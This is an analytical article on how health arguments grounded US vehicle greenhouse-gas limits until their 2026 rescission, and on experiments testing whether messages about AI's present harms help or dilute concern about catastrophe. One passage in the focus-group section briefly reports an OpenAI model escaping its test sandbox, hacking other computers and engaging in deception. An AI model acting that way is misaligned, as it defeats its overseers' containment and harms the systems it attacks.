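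## Health as the legal ground for greenhouse gas limits in the United States

For sixteen years, harm to health gave the US federal government a legal duty to limit greenhouse gases from cars, whether or not voters found the health argument convincing. The duty came from the Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote mainly to deal with smog and soot. In February 2026 the Trump administration concluded that the part of the Act that created this duty had never covered climate change. The courts have not yet ruled on whether it was right.

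### What the law asks

Section 202(a) of the Act covers pollution from new vehicles and applies to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to find that the pollution is dangerous in this sense and that the vehicles contribute to it. An administrator who makes both findings has to set limits.

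Makers of lead additives fought limits on leaded petrol in court, arguing that EPA hadn't proved that the lead harmed anyone. EPA won, and in 1977 Congress added the words "reasonably be anticipated" to the test so that officials could act before they had such proof. The test therefore covers future as well as present harm.

The Act also covers threats to welfare, which it defines broadly to include crops, property, weather and climate. A finding about welfare alone would have been enough to require limits, so climate campaigners never strictly needed the health argument.

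In 1999, 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying the Clean Air Act didn't let it regulate the gases for their effect on the climate. Massachusetts and 11 other states challenged the refusal, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Act's definition of an air pollutant easily covers carbon dioxide, because it includes more or less any substance that enters the outdoor air.

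Health played little part in the Supreme Court's ruling in Massachusetts v. EPA. Massachusetts had to show that climate change was injuring it before it could sue, and the majority relied on the coastline the state was losing to the sea. The Court told EPA to decide, on the science, whether greenhouse gases endangered health or welfare, or to explain why it couldn't, but didn't order it to set limits. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that EPA could reasonably take "air pollution" to mean dirty air near the ground.

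George W. Bush's EPA drafted a finding that December. According to press reports the following year, White House officials avoided receiving it by leaving the email unopened. The decision passed to the Obama administration.

### The 2009 finding

On 7 December 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations. Its health reasons were much like those doctors were giving at the time. Heatwaves kill people, and warmer weather makes ozone smog worse. Some diseases carried by food and water would probably spread. Extreme weather would cause more deaths, injuries, infections and stress-related illness. All of these harms depend on a change in the climate, not on breathing carbon dioxide.

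EPA also had to show that American vehicles contributed to the problem. They produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005. The agency acknowledged that it would usually want a larger share for local pollution, but argued that a global problem has many contributors and each has to do its part.

According to the Congressional Research Service, only the vehicle limits directly depended on the finding, though people often describe it as the basis of all federal climate rules. Rules for other sources cited the finding's science but had their own legal basis.

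| Source | Legal basis for greenhouse gas limits | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | The 2009 finding | EPA repealed all the limits in February |
| Aircraft | A separate finding from 2016 | The February repeal left them alone |
| Power plants | An older finding about power plants as a source of pollution | EPA repealed most of the 2024 limits in September and proposed repealing the rest |
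| Oil and gas facilities | A finding about these facilities as a source of pollution | The February repeal left them alone |

### Asthma and the Clean Power Plan

The Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's largest climate rule, aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32% below its 2005 level by 2030. Before announcing the first version in 2014, Obama recorded his weekly address at a children's hospital in Washington, where he had met patients with asthma. Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA, said the plan wasn't just about polar bears and melting ice caps. The next spring, Obama described on television how frightened he had been when his daughter Malia had trouble breathing at age four.

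EPA estimated that by 2030 the final plan would prevent up to 3,600 early deaths and 90,000 asthma attacks in children each year. The administration's most quotable figures were all for health co-benefits of cutting carbon dioxide, since power companies that burn less coal also emit less sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles and smog.

EPA valued the climate benefits in 2030 at $20 billion and the cleaner air at $14 billion to $34 billion, against costs of up to $8.4 billion. Cleaner air accounted for 41% to 63% of the total benefit.

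Opponents said EPA was counting the wrong benefit. Congress had given the agency a separate programme for fine particles, with its own procedures and limits. If the country needed less fine-particle pollution, they argued, EPA could require that directly, and probably more cheaply, instead of using the reduction to justify a rule about carbon.

Chief Justice John Roberts raised a similar worry in 2015, when the Supreme Court heard a case about mercury from power plants. EPA had estimated that its mercury rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the measurable benefits of reducing mercury would be only $4 million to $6 million. Nearly all of the tens of billions in total estimated benefits came from reducing fine particles. The Court ruled against EPA because the agency had ignored cost when deciding whether to regulate, but it did not decide whether such side benefits could count.

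Defenders of the Clean Power Plan replied that a child who avoids an asthma attack is better off whichever pollutant the rule targeted. White House guidance from the Bush years also told agencies to count indirect benefits along with indirect costs. This is clearly sound economics, because an analysis that includes a rule's indirect costs but leaves out the lives it indirectly saves will understate the rule's net benefit.

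The plan was also easier to defend than the mercury rule, because its climate benefits alone, at $20 billion, exceeded its costs. However, that figure included damage avoided all over the world. In 2010 a federal working group had suggested, very tentatively, that 7% to 23% of such benefits would go to the United States. Americans would then have gained $1.4 billion to $4.6 billion, which is less than even EPA's lower cost estimate of $5.1 billion. If only benefits to Americans counted, the plan was worth its cost only when the benefits of cleaner air were included.

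But the figures didn't show that a carbon limit was the best way to prevent asthma. Kriit and colleagues found that in the European Union, deaths from power-plant soot fell much faster than carbon dioxide emissions.

More than two dozen states challenged the Clean Power Plan. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. In 2022 the Court ruled 6–3 in *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress hadn't clearly allowed the agency to make power companies switch from coal to cleaner sources. The question was who had the power to decide, so the justices didn't need to dispute the asthma figures. By then power companies had already met the plan's 2030 target, mostly because gas and renewable energy had become cheaper.

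### The argument for rescinding the finding

Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA, rescinded the 2009 finding on 12 February 2026 and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. The change took effect on 20 April. EPA claims it will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

The agency had proposed the change in 2025 with a much longer list of reasons, including that climate science was too uncertain. In FactCheck.org's *Q&A on the Trump EPA's Effort to Curtail Regulation* (2025), law professor Patrick Parenteau called the list a "smorgasbord" from which the administration hoped the courts would accept something. EPA's final version, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), drops the scientific argument. Zeldin still had "concerns" about the science but based the decision on the agency's legal powers.

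EPA's main argument is that "air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. For example, a family living beside a highway breathes exhaust from passing cars. The carbon dioxide from those cars, however, mixes with other countries' emissions throughout the atmosphere and warms the planet slightly, which makes a heatwave somewhere a little more deadly. According to *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, a summary by the law firm Taft, EPA holds that the Act requires more than such an "attenuated chain of causation".

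EPA also relies on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to the Clean Power Plan. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. And EPA argues that the vehicle limits are futile because, by its modelling, even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

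The wording of the Act is a problem for EPA's main argument. Congress listed climate as part of "welfare" and asked only whether a source contributes to the pollution. The majority in 2007 also decided that Congress had used broad words so that the law could cover unforeseen dangers. EPA's best reply is probably that Congress dealt with the ozone layer, another global problem, in a separate part of the Act, which may suggest that Congress writes special rules when it wants EPA to tackle global problems.

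The futility argument is weaker. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* that several of EPA's "statutory" arguments still depend on disputing climate science. Futility also depends on what one measures, because a change too small to detect in the global temperature can still kill many people. By the Lancet Countdown's estimates, warming caused roughly 508,000 heat deaths in 2023. If American vehicles had produced 1% of that warming, and deaths rose in proportion, their share would be about 5,000 deaths that year. New standards could not have prevented those deaths, since they can only affect future emissions.

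Better estimates of heat deaths won't decide the case, because EPA can accept them all and still argue that the Clean Air Act covers only people harmed by pollution in the air around them.

The same reading lets the agency separate present harm from future harm. EPA stresses that the rescission leaves its rules on traditional pollutants in place, so carmakers must still control the exhaust that people breathe. Carbon limits had also reduced some of that exhaust. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 analyses of the vehicle limits estimated the health effects of other pollutants, but the 2026 analysis of the limits' repeal did not. The repeal had net benefits in three of that analysis's four scenarios.

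### Doctors and states in court

On 18 February, the day the government published the repeal, a coalition led by health organisations sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The American Public Health Association's *Petition for Review* is the lead petition, and the petitioners include the American Lung Association and the Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments. They argue that the repeal breaks both the Clean Air Act and the law on how agencies make rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026).

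Some petitioners also wanted EPA to reconsider. According to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, environmental groups argued that the agency had relied on modelling and arguments it had never shown the public.

The states are almost evenly divided. Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, and the District of Columbia sued EPA. Twenty-five states asked to join on EPA's side in the *Motion of States of West Virginia, Kentucky, and 23 Other States*. Two Republican senators also supported the agency in the *Brief of Senators Ted Cruz and Cynthia Lummis as Amici Curiae*.

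The latest important ruling, on 5 October 2026, was procedural. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records that the court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal while the case continues. The court also refused to pause the case while EPA considered the requests for reconsideration, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. A decision on the merits is therefore unlikely before 2027. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on that court.

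On 14 September EPA (2026) repealed most of the greenhouse gas limits that the Biden administration had set for power plants in 2024, projecting savings of $310 billion, and proposed removing all remaining greenhouse gas standards for the industry. The proposal extends the reasoning behind the February decision, according to the Associated Press story in ABC7 New York's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026). The story also cites an estimate that the environmental rules the Trump administration has targeted could prevent 30,000 deaths a year. That estimate covers far more than climate rules, so it is a poor guide to what the power-plant limits alone would have achieved.

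Twenty-one people aged between 1 and 27 challenged the power-plant repeal on 16 November, arguing that it violates their constitutional rights to life and liberty. The lead petitioner, Eva Lighthiser, says the repeal allows more pollution into "the air we breathe and the climate we depend upon" (Drugmand, 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*). Like Obama, she combines the harms of air pollution and climate change, which EPA's reading of the law would treat separately.

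### Strong limits, but no truce

After EPA made its finding, the health and welfare test let it regulate a huge industry without a new vote in Congress. The agency set its first greenhouse gas standards for passenger cars in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011, and later tightened them. No climate message in the experiments has produced a comparable result. But the campaigners who petitioned in 1999 could use a law that already protected health, and they needed to persuade only five justices and a sympathetic administration.

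The health ground did little to win over Republican politicians. In June 2010, six months after the finding, all 41 Republican senators and six Democrats voted to overturn it, but they lost 47 to 53. The public was less divided. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll in June 2014, about 70% of Americans, including most Republicans, wanted the government to limit greenhouse gases from power plants. Republican-led states still sued, perhaps because few people cared enough about the issue to base their votes on it.

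Basing the limits on health did not make them last either. The Act left the crucial judgment to EPA's administrator, whom the president chooses. A new president could therefore reverse the finding without persuading Congress, although the courts may still block the change.

Campaigners for limits on frontier AI could have the same problem if they relied on a law about present harms. A later government might argue that a statute written to protect children from chatbots doesn't cover a catastrophe caused by a model that children don't use. Legislators could prevent that by naming catastrophic risk in the statute, but campaigners would then have to argue openly for including it.

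## Experiments on AI messages: present harms against catastrophe

Campaigners for frontier limits fear that talk of AI's present harms will weaken concern about catastrophe. Most of the public argument has been about the opposite concern, that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected to such warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk assessment, quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

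*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this complaint. Critics blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI, and for the prominence of technology executives in the debate. For each effect, one has to ask whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it left less attention for present harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build AI then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that warnings could distract people if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and played down current harms.

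Testing how a warning affects its readers is much easier than tracing how a public debate affects investment or the influence of executives.

### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments on a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, another 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't change them afterwards to fit the results.

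People in each of three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about the damage it does to society now, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across the three groups.

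Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
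|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Some of those would pass an ordinary significance test by chance, so they applied a stricter test, which the table also uses.

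The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. The average rating rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, as it would if slightly more than one reader in four moved up one point. The effect is a little less secure than the first row suggests, because the rise of 0.31 on a ten-point version of the question in the third study didn't pass the stricter test.

Only one result points towards displacement. In the second study, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found no such fall. The published p-values imply that it could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not a much bigger one. In the first study, the extinction headlines made immediate harms seem more plausible.

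This is good evidence against the simple version of the critics' complaint. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the complaint himself, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

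She had reason to be careful. Participants rated how likely and how serious AI's dangers were just minutes after reading about them. Those ratings are not quite the same as worry, since someone can keep believing that AI will destroy jobs while thinking about it less and less. The experiments also can't show what happens to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects which projects get funding, which experts get a hearing and what regulators attend to.

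### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The psychological idea behind displacement, called the finite pool of worry, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea in research on climate risk. In a study of Argentine farmers published in 2004, she and two colleagues found that a forecast of bad weather raised the farmers' worry about the climate and lowered their worry about politics, although nothing in politics had changed.

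The covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. If the pool of worry were finite, concern about climate change should have dropped. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign of a drop. Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, reported in 2023 that people who worried more about covid also tended to worry more about climate change. That correlation could arise because some people worry about everything, but the British survey largely avoids this problem because it followed individuals over time.

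Sisco and colleagues did find that people paid less attention to climate change while covid filled the news, even though they were no less worried about it.

For AI campaigners, this suggests that messages about present harms are less likely to reduce concern about catastrophe than to compete with it for time. A parent who reads about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself probably won't become less worried about extinction. But a legislator who has one afternoon a month for AI may spend it on chatbots, and a newspaper with one AI reporter may assign that reporter to cover them. Surveys that ask people how worried they are would not measure this effect.

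Unlike covid and climate change, the two harms also belong to the same subject, so worry should spread more easily from one to the other. Someone who learns that a company released a product that hurt children may trust that company less with something far more powerful.

### The result that dilution requires

Hoes and Gilardi showed that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms. Messages about present harms could still dilute concern about extinction.

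Participants in their third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. People therefore already believed firmly in the immediate harms when they read the extinction headlines. Their belief in catastrophe is weaker, so it may be easier to change. After a month of stories about biased hiring software, a reader might conclude that the dangers of AI are serious but ordinary, and that talk of extinction was hype.

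Hoes and Gilardi collected most of the data needed to check whether reading about immediate harms displaces concern about existential risks, as frontier campaigners fear. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, and people in every group rated existential risks. If that group's ratings were lower than the control group's, that would be displacement. The article reports effect sizes only for the extinction headlines, because the dispute at the time was about those. But the researchers have posted their data and code, so anyone with some statistical training could run the comparison.

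They also asked people in the first study to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and asked people in the second about policies for governing AI. The article doesn't discuss how the headlines affected their answers. Those answers could give a first look at policy support, though "responsible development" is vague enough to appeal to people who would oppose any real limit on frontier models.

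### Picking the best and worst message

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

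The study used best–worst ranking, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages out of 18 and picked the most and the least compelling, repeating this for 15 rounds with a new random four each time. The method is popular because people who rate messages one by one tend to give nearly all of them high marks, while ranking makes them choose.

Suppose ten people each see the same four messages and pick the best and the worst. One simple way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide the result by the number of times it appeared, which here is ten.

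| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Children | 4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 7 | −0.7 |

The scores are only relative, like those for the paired climate statements in the five-country experiment. They always add up to zero, so some message has to come out negative, and the extinction message may not have put people off even though its score was negative. The scores also don't show whether any of the four messages would get these people to sign a petition.

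The scores also hide disagreement. A message that five people pick as best and five pick as worst scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks. A campaign that needs a few thousand dedicated volunteers might do better with the divisive message, even though half the audience picks it as worst.

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. One unpopular message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, greatly lowered the score for mental health. Without it, people picked the mental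 health messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in their results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is still useful for a campaign that has room for only one message on a leaflet. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction messages fail, but the ranking is much weaker evidence for that. They also relied on people's own judgment of what would make them act, and Levine and Kline's emails showed that even a campaign organisation can be badly wrong about which message wins signatures.

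The answers about jobs give another reason for doubt. In focus groups run by the same researchers, participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a problem for politics to solve. They tended to feel that retraining was their own responsibility. So people may rank a message about jobs first but respond to it by retraining rather than by writing to their representative.

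### An argument for starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Two of the four, Trippenbach and Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public more engaged with the risks of AI, and a third, Jai Bhambra, works for the campaign agency Blue State. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They take catastrophic risk seriously and want to use concern about jobs and children to get rules that would reduce it. Their result supports the strategy they wanted to recommend, though this doesn't make the survey wrong.

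They give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to talk of extinction. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how quickly AI could improve. And people engage more readily with things that relate to their own lives, which an AI takeover doesn't. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject.

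That claim is too strong, because five headlines about extinction were enough to make Hoes and Gilardi's participants think AI more capable of causing it, so ordinary people can take in the idea. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. The first mechanism rests on terror management theory, which predicts that people reminded of death will defend their worldview more fiercely. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories tried to repeat a classic experiment from that field and found practically no effect.

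The argument about personal experience is more convincing and needs little theory, because almost everyone knows a child and has needed a job.

Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches to show what the public responds to outside a survey. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the statement came out, and then stayed low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" then rose together.

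Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in the same weeks, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the suicide story. If they are right, news of a present harm briefly increased interest in extinction rather than displacing it. This is only weak evidence, because search figures are volatile and the number of searches was tiny, but little other evidence on the question comes from real events.

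Trippenbach and colleagues connect a teenager's death to limits on frontier models by arguing that the measures needed to prevent such deaths are also useful against catastrophe. They list safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator set up to check whether chatbots are safe for teenagers would have staff, legal powers and experience that it could later use on more dangerous models.

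Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might settle for age restrictions, parental controls or warning labels, which would calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI. They think campaigners can prevent this by presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs general oversight. Their survey can't show whether that works, because it ended once people had picked their messages, and nobody asked them which laws they wanted.

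### Anger about data centres in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, ran an experiment closer to what a campaigner needs. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the Lab describes a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. The subjects included environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction. The Lab published the results in March 2026.

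On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scored the other arguments relative to the best one. If so, the index shows the order of the arguments and roughly how far apart they were, but not how many readers each made willing to act. For example, if the environmental argument made an extra 14% of readers willing to act, the extinction argument might have added 2%. The scores would be the same if the environmental argument had added only 1.4%, but the differences between the arguments would then be too small to matter much.

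Petition signatures would be easier to interpret. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support, the Lab planned to record what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

That is far more than the 1% who signed after Levine and Kline's emails. But people answering a survey are already thinking about the subject and need only click once more, so a campaign shouldn't expect close to a quarter of the public to sign. The total also includes people who would have signed whatever they read.

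If each person read one of the 11 arguments and the groups were equal, each group had about 315 people. With about a quarter signing, the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Groups of that size are large enough to distinguish a very good argument from a very bad one, but not to rank all 11 reliably.

The Lab also found that anger was more closely tied to action than fear or anxiety was, but this is a risky basis for campaigners to try to make people angry. Someone who already resents technology companies will probably feel angrier when reading about them and also be more willing to sign, whether or not the anger itself has any effect. Readers can also get angry at the message, as happened in the American climate experiment on security messages.

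ZNetwork's article uses the results to urge climate funders to support campaigns against data centres. The Climate Emergency Fund, which funds those campaigns, is also on the Lab's list of recent donors. This is a reason to want the detailed results, though the Lab also takes funding from people with other interests.

Jobs came first in the American results but well behind the environment in the British ones. The American survey had no environmental theme, and the message people pick as the most compelling may not be the one that gets them to act. But extinction came last in both countries, under two quite different methods, so it is fairly likely that extinction, in the wordings tested so far, is a poor subject for a message meant to get the general public to take a first small step.

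The most popular subject may not be the best one for a campaign to limit frontier AI, because a company can answer complaints about water use by changing its cooling system, without changing its models.

### A model that got out

Both of those tests treated present harms and catastrophe as rival subjects, but a campaigner with more than a few seconds can use one to lead up to the other. Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried this in two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes these sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

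The firm expected that a script should start with AI's current problems and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk. The current problems included jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. The script then called for six measures:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would also need a "kill switch" to turn off their AI in a crisis.
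- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centres.

In the first round, people supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners may be able to win support for testing without convincing most voters that AI could kill everyone. The result also fits the experience with climate change, where people who doubted the science still liked cleaner energy and healthier air.

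However, only some of these measures would limit frontier models. Testing and a kill switch come closest, but requiring companies to test a model is much weaker than being able to stop its release. Engagious doesn't report asking about approval before release or a cap on development, which are the limits companies would fight hardest. People may also like six sensible-sounding measures in a discussion group but care very little whether any becomes law.

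The first script did less well at making catastrophe believable. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Starting with present harms was evidently not enough to persuade conservatives of the larger danger.

Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that talk of future risks no longer struck people as fearmongering.

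The incident was a present harm that also gives reason to think AI might one day escape human control, because a model breaking out of a test and attacking other computers is a small version of the same problem. A data centre that uses up a town's water gives no such reason. The incident also meets the shared-cause condition, since a rule that forced companies to contain their models during testing would reduce both the present harm and the future one. If the finding holds up, campaigners may gain more from choosing the present harm most like the catastrophe they fear than from choosing the most upsetting one.

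Conservatives grudgingly accepted government action after hearing about the risks, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would remain unrestrained if the United States limited itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules at all.

Focus groups are useful for hearing how people reason and for finding phrases that don't persuade, such as the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves. They are a poor way to measure how much a message changes opinion, because participants hear one another's views and a confident speaker can persuade the others. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with people who heard no script, so its statement about a sizable effect is a judgment.

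The two rounds differed in more than the incident. In the second, Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could three more weeks of news about AI.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, and participants didn't believe much of it. That is encouraging for campaigners, but the firm thought the script's arguments were weak. An AI company with a large advertising budget would presumably drop the promises of miraculous health and longevity and talk about China instead, since conservative men raised that worry unprompted.

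### The missing experiment

None of these tests measures dilution directly. Hoes and Gilardi tested the effects of extinction headlines. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages, and Social Change Lab compared people's willingness to act on different harms. Engagious always discussed catastrophe after present harms, so nobody in its groups heard about present harms alone.

Campaigners need an experiment that randomly assigns people to four groups. One group would read only about present harms, another only about catastrophe, and a third about both, linked by an incident like the escaped model. The fourth would read nothing. The researchers would then ask everyone how worried they were about catastrophe and whether they supported particular frontier limits, such as government approval before release. They would also offer everyone a real petition for one of those limits, not for "AI regulation"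 in general, and repeat the questions a month later.

An experiment to detect this dilution would have to be large. Suppose half the public supports approval before release, and the message about present harms lowers that to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, or nearly 18,000 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi's third study had about 1,200 people in each group, if the groups were equal, enough to detect a change of around 6 points. If a study of that size found no dilution, it would rule out a collapse in support, but not the change of a few points that climate messages typically produce.

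Even this experiment would test only the effect of hearing about present harms, not the effect of government action on them. To test that, researchers could tell half of the participants that a law protecting children from chatbots had just passed and the other half that it had failed. If those told it had passed were less supportive of limits on the most capable models, that would suggest voters treat a child-safety law as a substitute for such limits. If they were more supportive, that would be the first experimental evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' hope that one law leads to the next.

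## Present harms and frontier limits in the politics of AI

American states have passed some laws against AI's present harms and others aimed at frontier models, so we can compare who backed them and what they do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one of each within two weeks in the autumn of 2025.

### A chatbot law and a frontier law

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Megan Garcia campaigned for it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with one. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with users who mention suicide. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Very few legislators voted against SB 243, but Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had withdrawn its support after late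 amendments weakened the bill. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill the group preferred, which would have kept many of these chatbots away from children altogether.

SB 53 covers the developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on both present harms and catastrophe. The AI company Anthropic also endorsed it. Newsom had vetoed a tougher frontier bill the year before.

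So in both cases the governor accepted a mild law and refused a strict one. A bill's chances may depend less on its subject than on what it would cost the companies.

People who care about present harms will sometimes campaign for a frontier law. In December 2025 more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media, asked New York Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the RAISE Act unchanged, though the Act dealt with catastrophes. Hochul signed it, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the provision that would have limited frontier development most directly, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

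Illinois followed in 2026 and added yearly outside audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the three states' general approach, arguing that required transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but these laws don't let a state block a model's release, even if a published plan shows that the model is dangerous.

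Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The proposals have become much stronger since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

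| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | What it requires | Can it stop a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California (law) | Chatbots harming children | Suicide procedures, reminders for children | No |
| Local refusals of data centres | Water use, power bills, noise | No construction on that site | No, though they may delay computing capacity |
| SB 53, California (law) | Catastrophe | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
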